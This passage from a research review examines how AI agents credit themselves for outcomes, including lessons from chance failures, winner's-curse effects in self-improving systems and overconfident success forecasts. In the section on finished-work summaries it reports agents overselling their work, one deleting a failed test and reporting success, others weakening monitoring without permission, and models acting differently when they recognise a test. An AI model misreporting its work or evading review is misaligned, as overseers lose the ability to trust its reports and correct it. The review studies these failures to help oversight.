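Nakayashiki also tried two other ways of writing lessons. The first added a note to ReasoningBank's instructions, asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used a single instruction for successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

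| Model | ReasoningBank lesson | Lesson with the added note | Lesson from the single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
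| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of all 11** | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Three models never made the error, and Qwen 3.8 Max made it in well over a third of the tasks. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they read them. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote after a failure but never chose it. Grok 4.7 made the error even though its lessons never named that tool.

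Both remedies lowered the average, but neither helped every model, and Mistral Large 4 barely changed with either. The single instruction did better overall, but it combined two changes, so either the shared wording or the invitation to leave things as they are could explain the improvement. Nakayashiki tested the remedies only with uninformative failures, so an agent with the same instructions might also fail to learn from a tool that really has broken.

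The fourth kind of note contained only an order to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never followed that order and Grok 4.7 followed it in 4 of 1,024 answers, but the lessons both models drew from chance failures still misled them. The effect therefore isn't just obedience to stored text, and a security test that only plants false instructions in an agent's memory would have missed it.

An average model in this setting loses little by switching tools after a failure. Suppose the better tool succeeds 85% of the time and the worse one 60%. If the agent switches after 11.6% of failures and otherwise chooses correctly, it uses the worse tool in about 1.7% of runs, and its success rate falls by 0.4 points. At Qwen 3.8 Max's switching rate, it falls by 1.5 points. Real agents may do better or worse, because they collect many lessons and often have no reliable log to check them against.

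### Why a lucky success had little effect

The models almost never kept using the worse tool after it happened to succeed, as an agent that took credit for good luck would. They chose it 0.4% of the time when given the lesson from the lucky success and 0.3% of the time when given an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

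In the experiment, the models overreacted to bad luck but did not take credit for good luck. Self-serving attribution would have produced the opposite pattern, with the models blaming chance for failures and crediting good judgment for successes. But they were writing about a scripted run by an unnamed agent, so they had no success of their own to claim.

The method may also have caused part of the difference. Under ReasoningBank's failure instruction, the model has to propose ways to prevent the failure, which encourages switching tools. Under the success instruction, it doesn't have to look for a mistake. The scripted agent also gave a reason for its choice only when it chose the better tool. Every session had a long log, which made it easy to see that the lucky tool was worse. An agent without such a log might well give a lucky tool too much credit.

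Nakayashiki measured decisions rather than stated beliefs. A model could write an exaggerated account of why a tool worked and still pick the right tool from the log.

### What agents use from their records

Agents can also store scores without any written lesson. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents take from such records by changing one feature of a stored history at a time. Swapping the scores of different actions changed the choices of the tested language models, but moving each action together with its score to another place in the list did not.

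The models' decisions depended on which score belonged to which action, so a lucky score can mislead an agent even if the agent reads its records correctly. In a series of planned experiments, altered scores led the agent to explore the wrong options and lowered its final performance, even though it kept taking new measurements.

Other kinds of memory can also be sensitive to order. Xu and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read records one at a time, to choose the action with the highest total score. Reordering the records changed 54% to 80% of their choices, even though the totals stayed the same. In such a system, the effect of a lucky result could depend on when it happened.

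### The best of many useless changes

Choosing the best of many noisy results makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose an agent tries ten changes to a program, none of which has any effect. The baseline's true score is known, but each new score includes random noise with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above the baseline. Because of this effect, called the winner's curse, the option with the highest measured score usually has a lower true score.

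| Useless changes tried | Average lead of the best one | Chance that at least one leads by a full point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.8 points | 40% |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 82% |
| 30 | 2.0 points | 99% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | almost 100% |

The apparent gain disappears, on average, when the agent tests the winner again. An agent that skips this second test will wrongly credit its change for the gain. It makes the same mistake when a retry succeeds by chance after a useless edit and the agent credits the edit.

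A useless change can also outscore a real improvement by chance. If one of the ten changes really adds a point and the other nine do nothing, the useful change gets the highest score only about a third of the time.

### Agents that keep every apparent improvement

Many systems that improve themselves keep a change if it raises their score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this rule greedy acceptance and tests it on small Qwen2.5 models whose instructions another model kept editing. After each edit, the program compared scores on the same 40 problems. If an agent solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a useless edit will often seem to help.

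In the main test, no large improvement was available. ZayxShawn judged each accepted edit on 120 other problems and counted it as false if accuracy there did not rise:

| Model | Edits accepted per run, greedy | Share false | Change in accuracy over the run | Edits accepted per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
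| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

PACE is ZayxShawn's alternative to the greedy rule. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and counts only those that exactly one version solves. If the edit is useless, each version is equally likely to be the one that solves them. PACE starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the new version for each of these problems. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss.

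In a fair game, the chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the player continues. The program can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough and still accept a useless edit at most 5% of the time. This limit applies to each edit separately, so 100 useless edits could still produce five false acceptances on average. Two other statistical tests also accepted fewer than one edit per run, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring strong evidence rather than from this particular test.

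Edits marked "false" in the table are not necessarily harmful. The 3B model's edits were all false, but its accuracy did not fall. Results on 120 problems are also noisy, so some useless edits would pass this check by chance and some small improvements would fail it. With three runs per model, the 1.5B model's 3.1-point drop could be due to chance.

ZayxShawn also tested runs in which one real improvement was available, by starting the agent with a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of them false, while PACE made only the correct change. For the 1.5B model, both methods gained 57 points. When the harmful instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. A strict test will miss some small real gains, so it can lead to worse performance than greedy acceptance if useless edits do no damage.

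### Rising scores without better agents

In a much larger study, *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in current methods for improving agents. They examined seven methods that edit an agent's instructions, stored skills, memories or surrounding software without changing the model. They ran the methods 1,030 times with six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3.

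One study tested the selection step on its own, using 100 written skills for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. It measured each skill's quality over repeated runs, then checked how often the usual selection methods identified the better of two skills. Selecting by the result of one run was right 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin flip. Language models that read the full record of the run did no better, at 45% to 49%.

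Harmful skills made up 31% of the collection but 62% of the skills accepted after one run. The second figure has an uncertainty of plus or minus 43 points, so it doesn't show that selection was worse than random.

Zeng and colleagues also followed two of the methods over eight complete runs each. Measured scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the runs. When they retested the same versions with eight attempts per task instead of one, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The apparent progress had come from repeatedly accepting versions that scored well by chance.

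The collections that Zeng and colleagues tested did contain useful skills. The best single skill in one set of 100 scored 8.3 points above the average, but chance could explain this lead, as it could the agents' scores. Each skill had 160 test runs, which gives a standard error of up to 4 points, so the best of 100 equally good skills could score as much as 10 points above the average. A comparison that allows for this gives stronger evidence. When they chose the best skill for each task, the improvement was 3.3 to 3.4 points more than they would expect if all the skills were equally good.

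Researchers who compare these methods face the same difficulty as the agents. In 171 published results, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and only 6 of those results were averaged over more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 23 runs of each method.

Some reported gains were far larger than the noise, but many of these had another explanation. Zeng and colleagues found that adding a single rule to the original agent typically reproduced 90% of the gain, often because the grader accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Repeating the original test would have confirmed that the edits raised the score, even though they didn't make the agent much better at the task.

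### Noise checks in automated research

Some systems that run long series of experiments now guard against lucky results. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that built a player for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online strategy game with a lot of chance. The agents registered about 10,000 experiments in 20 days. At one point, they tested many saved versions of the player on a set of random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a game's chance events, and picked the best one. It seemed to have gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on those seeds, but it was 0.7 points worse on new ones. The system then required every candidate to pass a second test on seeds not used to select it.

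The agents also caught a more unusual error in a search method that tried out moves in copies of the game. The method seemed to raise the share of first places by 23.6 percentage points, but the copies had inherited the state of the random number generator, so the search had access to upcoming cards and battle results. With fresh random numbers, the gain disappeared (−0.65 points, plus or minus 1.14). Pakhomov and Nijkamp had to preserve the random sequence to replay a run exactly, but a player must not have access to it when choosing a move.

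With these checks in place, the player's share of first places in games on unseen seeds still rose from 1.9% to 41.5% over 23 versions, and it reached the top 100 on its server in live play.

In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), teams of agents propose and run experiments while a shared record keeps track of the best program so far. If a new program's lead is within the measured noise, the agents run it again with a second seed before adopting it. This helps, but a useless change that has a 50% chance of beating the current best score on each run will still do so twice in a row 25% of the time.

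In one test, the teams started from an already improved program for training a small language model. They accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was a "noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion", which appears to be a new measurement of the old program rather than an improvement to it. Counting accepted improvements can therefore overstate what the agents achieved.

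### Which of the edits mattered

Confirming an improvement does not show which of an agent's edits produced it. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 tune the training of two spacecraft controllers, one to meet another spacecraft and one to dock without entering a forbidden zone. They measured how much the results varied between ten random seeds, then tested the best settings on ten new seeds.

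The second test changed which settings counted as best. In the docking task, where lower scores are better, the settings that produced the agent's best single result, 0.33, averaged 0.61 on ten new seeds. Another set averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so it replaced them. Both sets were far better than the starting settings, which averaged 8.45, so luck had affected the choice between good candidates but not the overall gain.

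Jain and Linares then undid the agent's edits one at a time, keeping the others in place. The comparison action for each edit was leaving that setting at its default. In the first task, five of nine edits mattered on their own. Undoing any one of the other four made no clear difference, but undoing all four together increased the average error from 0.10 to 0.19 metres. An agent that judged each edit separately would have concluded that those four did nothing.

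In the docking task, only two edits clearly mattered on their own: using more example flights and training for longer. A version with just those two still met the target. The learning rate also seemed important until Jain and Linares measured the noise over more seeds. An agent explaining its success in this task could easily have credited many edits it didn't need.

### Accepted changes and the agent's beliefs

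Many of these systems apply a fixed rule to choose what to keep, regardless of the agent's judgment. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent repeatedly rewrites another's code. The program keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher than the best version so far on data that the agent being rewritten never sees. In an eight-day run, it kept 7 of 99 rewrites. The final version also beat the original on four benchmarks not used in the selection, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing the best score.

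Noise remained a problem in other comparisons. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting, it continued to find improvements, but results varied so much, and further runs cost so much, that the researchers couldn't tell whether it was better at rewriting than the agent it replaced.

A rule of this kind limits what we can learn from the results about an agent's judgment. The rule may let the program keep a useless edit after a lucky score, even if the agent never believed that the edit helped. A strict rule may also reject a useless edit while the agent that proposed it remains convinced of its value. ZayxShawn's high rates of false acceptance are therefore evidence about the rule, not evidence that the agents had an illusion of control.

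Lucky scores can still influence an agent's beliefs, because the agent usually sees them. In AIDE², the rewriting agent reads the earlier versions and their scores before it proposes the next one. In *AutoScientists*, after a new program becomes the best so far, some agents look for the features that caused the improvement and propose variants that share them. If the improvement was only noise, these agents still have to find an explanation, even though no feature caused it. ReasoningBank's instruction likewise requires a model to explain a failure that happened by chance.

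How much of a measured gain an agent should believe depends on how large real effects usually are compared with the noise. If real effects average zero and both they and the noise follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

estimated effect = measured gain × v / (v + n)

where v is the variance of the real effects and n is the variance of the noise. Zeng and colleagues found that the noise on Terminal-Bench typically had a standard deviation of around 4 points. If real effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, then v is 4 and n is 16, so an agent that measures a gain of 5 points should expect a real effect of only 1.

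One could test an agent's belief by asking it how much each edit will change the score, before the experiment and again after seeing the result, and then running the versions with and without the edit on many new seeds. Jain and Linares's system already records part of this by having the agent write down before each experiment why it expects the change to work and what result would count as a failure. If the agent's estimate after a lucky score is close to the full gain in that experiment, it is crediting the edit with gains that came from luck.

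## What agents tell their overseers about their own effect

An overseer is the person or system that reads an agent's reports and decides what the agent may do next. Overseers can't replay every run, so they often rely on the agent's account of what it did and what difference that made.

### What overseers decide from these reports

Overseers use agents' reports to decide whether to accept finished work. That decision depends mostly on whether the work is good, so a well-calibrated forecast of success may be all they need. But a wrong claim about the agent's influence can still do harm. If a bug had already disappeared, as in one condition of ImpasseBench, an agent that reports "my change fixed it" gives the overseer a reason to keep a useless change.

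Overseers also decide how much an agent may do without supervision. Suppose an agent restarts only services with mild failures, and 98% of them recover, but 95% would have recovered without it. An overseer who lets the agent handle severe failures because of its 98% record is relying almost entirely on recoveries that would have happened anyway.

A report can also lead an overseer to repeat an action. In the running example, it takes ten restarts to gain one extra recovery, which may not be worth it if each restart interrupts other users. But if the agent claims all 90 recoveries in 100 incidents, nearly every restart appears to save a service.

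When something goes wrong, the overseer has to find what caused the harm. An agent that wrongly reports "the service would have stayed down anyway" draws attention away from its own restart. If it wrongly accepts the blame, an engineer may spend hours investigating the wrong step and leave the real cause in place.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Most research on what agents report about themselves measures success forecasts. The study by Kaddour and colleagues, whose forecasts for finished patches appeared at the start, also asked for forecasts at other times. Before the work, an agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. After the work, an agent reviewed the finished patch, in one version with instructions to look for bugs first. The table shows the average forecasts:

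| Model | Patches that worked | Forecast before the work | Forecast after the work | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

These numbers are forecasts, not estimates of the agent's influence. Overseers often have to choose between the agent and another agent or an engineer, and the forecasts don't show how much more the agent would add than either alternative.

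The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, the predicted chance of success was at least 70% in 62% of the forecasts for failed patches, but below 30% in only 11% of the forecasts for working patches.

An overseer also needs forecasts that separate working patches from broken ones. One measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 50%. After reviewing the patches, GPT scored 58%, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, all lower than the 62%, 64% and 53% they had scored before the work.

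Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help and may have made the forecasts less useful, although the differences are small enough to be chance. In one task, the agent that saw only the problem forecast a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that reviewed the patch found the code plausible and forecast 82%, but the patch failed.

Telling agents to look for bugs lowered every model's average forecast, but didn't always help an overseer tell broken patches from working ones. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for broken ones, which only brought the average closer to the truth. A statistical correction fitted to known results reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

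The other two models lowered their forecasts more for broken patches than for working ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points for broken patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, though neither difference is statistically significant. One patch that failed had added a missing field to a search. A reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working, but a reviewer looking for bugs noticed that later code would drop the field again and gave it 25%.

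Kaddour and colleagues also had agents assess runs at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, which was below its true success rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But forecasts for runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. An overseer who stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped runs that were going to succeed about as often as runs that were going to fail.

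Asking several models wouldn't have solved the problem. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but were right on only 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

The overconfidence doesn't come only from favouring one's own work. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. But models do rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own, according to *Self-Attribution Bias*.

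### Whether failure corrects a forecast

If agents were overconfident only because they lacked experience, telling them about their failures should correct it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models nine contracts for small programming tasks, one after another. For each contract, a model earned $1 if it accepted and solved the task, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. Before each decision, the model forecast its chance of success, with its earlier contracts and results still in its context.

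The experimenters chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting a contract with success probability p earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of success when its real chance is 50%, its forecast implies average earnings of 40 cents per contract, but its actual average is zero.

In this game, a model can calculate its influence on its earnings from its forecast alone, because it knows that declining pays zero. An agent that restarts a service also has to estimate what would happen if it left the service alone. Barkan and colleagues tested models' forecasts but not their ability to make this additional estimate, so their results don't show how well models judge their own influence.

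Every model was still overconfident by the ninth contract, even though on average half of its attempts had failed. Some models became more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the contracts from the fifth onwards, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and earned about nothing.

The models that earned more did so because they accepted fewer contracts. They had mostly not become much better at recognising which tasks they could solve. For example, a model that accepts 100 contracts and solves 50 of the tasks earns nothing. If it accepts only the 50 that look easiest and solves 30 of them, it earns $10, even if its ranking of the tasks is no better than before.

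Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were consistent with maximising expected benefit, with some aversion to risk, if one takes their stated probabilities at face value. This suggests that the models acted on their forecasts rather than producing them just to satisfy the prompt. It also means that a wrong forecast can lead to bad decisions even if the agent reasons well from it.

In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each, and gave a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they later solved than on tasks they later failed, so their forecasts best distinguished the two groups of tasks in the early steps.

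Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite, that confidence fell. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its chance of success, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another agent to evaluate the run and suggested that it look for signs of confusion. An overseer who sees confidence rise or fall during a run may therefore be seeing an effect of the prompt.

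The newest models in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are now more than a year old. Among the models tested, greater ability alone didn't reliably improve forecasts. On 1,140 single-step programming tasks, newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

Training can improve forecasts more directly. Hathidara, whose method reduced an agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, had Qwen2.5-7B state a probability of success with every action. At the end of the run, each stated probability c earned a reward of

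1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The best strategy under this rule is to state one's true expectation. If the real chance is 20%, answering 20% earns 0.84 on average and answering 90% earns 0.35.

The agent performed simulated household tasks and tried each task six times in every round of training, so it both succeeded and failed at many of them. It also got reward for completing the task. Its forecasts improved without lowering its success rate, which stayed at about 20%.

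Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Its average stated probability of success fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, probably because failed runs lasted longer. An agent that answered 5.7% at every step would therefore have had almost no calibration error.

Training also made the agent better at identifying early which runs would succeed. Of the early steps where it was most confident (the top 10%), 49% belonged to successful runs before training and 56% to 66% did after. An overseer who could let only a few runs continue unsupervised would have chosen better with the trained agent's forecasts.

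Hathidara tested what the agent had learned by comparing different tasks and by comparing different attempts at the same task. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it didn't become detectably better at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. In a second environment, a text adventure, it improved at this during the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full run.

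Knowing which tasks are hard helps in deciding when to call a person, but it provides little information about influence. Comparing attempts at the same task provides more because the difficulty is fixed, but one attempt may still go better than another because of luck.

The reward could be adapted to train estimates of influence. A developer would restore a run to the same state twice and continue it once with the action and once with the comparison action. The agent's estimate x would then earn

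1 − (x − (Y₁ − Y₀))²

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the results of the two continuations. If d is the true difference in the chance of success, the average penalty is (x − d)² plus the random variation in Y₁ − Y₀. The agent can't reduce the random part, so it earns most by answering d. A single pair gives only −1, 0 or 1, so training would need many pairs, and an agent could again earn a lot just by learning the average effect.

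### Overclaiming in summaries of finished work

Agents give numerical forecasts when asked, but most users instead read the summary an agent writes at the end of a task. That summary can be misleading even if it contains no probabilities.

Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, measured overselling in 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. She defined it as overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring unfinished work complete or hiding errors. In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. The agent mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning but left it out of the summary.

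A language model judged the sessions using detailed written rules. It counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed signs of malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as destructive changes that are hard to undo. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions (roughly 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work (roughly 4).

These rates don't include milder exaggeration. Zhang designed the rules mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the judge may have missed some severe cases. The two collections also differ in users and tasks. Each model appeared in a different, non-random part of the data, so the study can't show which model oversells least.

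The severe rate also doesn't measure how often agents make false claims about their influence. A judge can compare "I converted all the tests" with the record and find the deleted test. But if an agent restarts a service, sees it recover and writes "my restart fixed it", nothing in the record contradicts the claim, even if the service recovered for another reason. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that settling this requires actually running a comparison.

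In a controlled test, Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reports these results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

This is a large improvement, but the session in this test had clearly failed, so an honest summary only had to mention the failures. When a session succeeds, the agent can mislead in a different way, by claiming that the success depended on its work.

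*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes problems that Anthropic documented when its staff used Mythos 5 in 886 real sessions. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that does this may report a cause it never tested, even if its list of completed tasks is accurate.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false if it judged the harm to be low. A company that tells an agent to emphasise its own contribution could therefore get exaggerated reports, even from a model that is usually honest.

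Tests of this kind may also make models look more honest than they are in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that recognising a test had affected a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. cheema points out that Anthropic hasn't estimated how much this recognition changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

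The November system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes exercises in which experts used the model for scientific planning. The model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were when they were only small variations on existing work. A claim of novelty is partly a claim about influence, because it concerns what the model added to what people already knew.

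The experts also judged the model's influence. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it, and in another, 14 of 16 thought so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. These are only people's estimates, but because they specify the alternative, working without the model, one could check them by giving the same task to similar teams that don't have it.

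### What a reader needs to check an influence claim

"My restart fixed the service" gives an overseer nothing to check except whether a restart took place and the service recovered. A version that the overseer could check might read:

> I restarted the service once, at 14:02, and it was answering requests again at 14:06. I tried no other fixes. In last month's randomised trial, 180 of 200 similar failures recovered within ten minutes of a restart, and 160 of 200 recovered when left alone. A restart therefore raises the chance of recovery by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 17). This service would probably have recovered anyway. It seems from the logs that it had run out of memory, but I did not test this.

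When an agent reports the effect of an action, it should, most importantly, state which alternative it compared the action with. For example, an overseer may care more about how a restart compares with undoing the latest update than with doing nothing.

Overseers also need to know about every attempt, including the ones that failed. Otherwise, an agent that tries one useless fix after another until a service recovers on its own could report only the last fix and make it look like the cause of the recovery.

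The figures that apply also depend on earlier attempts. In the earlier example with equally common mild and severe failures, restarts fail in 2% of mild cases and 18% of severe ones, so nine out of ten services that stay down after a restart have a severe failure. If the severity hasn't changed, such a service has about an 84% chance of recovering with a second restart and 68% without one, a difference of about 16 percentage points. A reader who doesn't know about the first restart would assume a difference of 10.

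The expected result without the action has to come from similar cases. An agent would use a baseline of 65% if it compared its restart only with severe failures, and 95% if it used only mild ones. The overseer can decide in advance which features make two failures similar, so that the agent can't choose the baseline that makes its restart look more effective.

The uncertainty matters because the same recovery rates are weaker evidence when the sample is small. With 20 incidents in each group instead of 200, the interval would run from −12 to +32 points, which wouldn't be enough to conclude that restarts help at all. The interval also describes the average effect of a restart, not its effect in this incident. With recovery rates of 90% and 80%, at most 22% of the recoveries after a restart depended on it, so the report describes this recovery as likely to have happened anyway.

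Finally, the report separates what the agent tested from what it inferred. The agent observed that the service was answering requests, and the trial tested the average effect of restarts. The explanation that the service had run out of memory was an untested guess, and an engineer who took it as fact might add memory to a machine that doesn't need it.

### Whether asking for numbers leads to invention

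One objection to asking agents to quantify their effect is that they will give a number whether or not they have evidence for it. A made-up estimate like "+10 points, 95% interval 3 to 17" would leave the overseer worse off than a vague claim like "My restart helped", because it sounds like the result of an experiment.

The evidence partly supports this objection. Before attempting a set of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro forecast an average 99% chance of success, but it solved them only 22% of the time. Models have also done badly when asked directly about effects. GPT-4o mini gave a typical rating of 76 out of 100 to treatments that had no effect. When Du and colleagues asked models about the effect of reasoning steps, the models did little better than guessing.

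However, the agent doesn't have to supply most of the numbers itself:

| Part of the report | Where it can come from |
|---|---|
| The action, its time and the result | System log |
| Other attempts and discarded results | System log |
| Comparison action | A rule set by the overseer |
| Expected result without the action | Randomised trial or replay |
| Uncertainty | A calculation from the trial's counts |
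| What the agent tested | Log of test commands and their results |
| What the agent inferred | The agent |

A program can copy these items into the report, leaving the agent to write only the last one. It can also flag contradictions, such as when the agent claims one attempt and the log shows three. The agent must not be able to alter the log. Zhang found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions.

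The reply is weakest on the most important item, the expected result without the action. If an agent restarts every failed service, its log has no failed services that were left alone. If it restarts only the severe failures, comparing them with the milder ones it left alone is misleading, as described in the first section. Logs can supply this figure only if someone has withheld the action at random or replayed runs without it.

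Where no such data exist, the agent could give its own estimate and label it as an estimate. There is some evidence that agents can usefully report separate judgments. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asked agents for two numbers at each step: their confidence that the action would bring them closer to completing the task, and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. If the second number was high, the agent asked the user a question.

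Half of the tasks in this test left out important details. Matsnev scored how well the agents asked questions when tasks needed them, penalizing both missed and unnecessary questions. On household tasks, the average score across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence number. A single low number can mean that the action is difficult or that the request is unclear, and the agent should respond differently in each case.

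This shows that a more specific question can produce a more useful answer, but neither number measures the agent's influence. An action can bring the agent closer to its goal and still be worse than an available alternative. Matsnev also prompted the agents without training them, and notes that overconfidence remains a known weakness of this approach.

An overseer can use the calibration test from the first section to find out how far to trust such estimates. The report can then show each estimate next to the effects measured for similar past estimates. Until someone has run that test, the most accurate report may be short: "I restarted the service and it recovered. I don't know whether it would have recovered without the restart."
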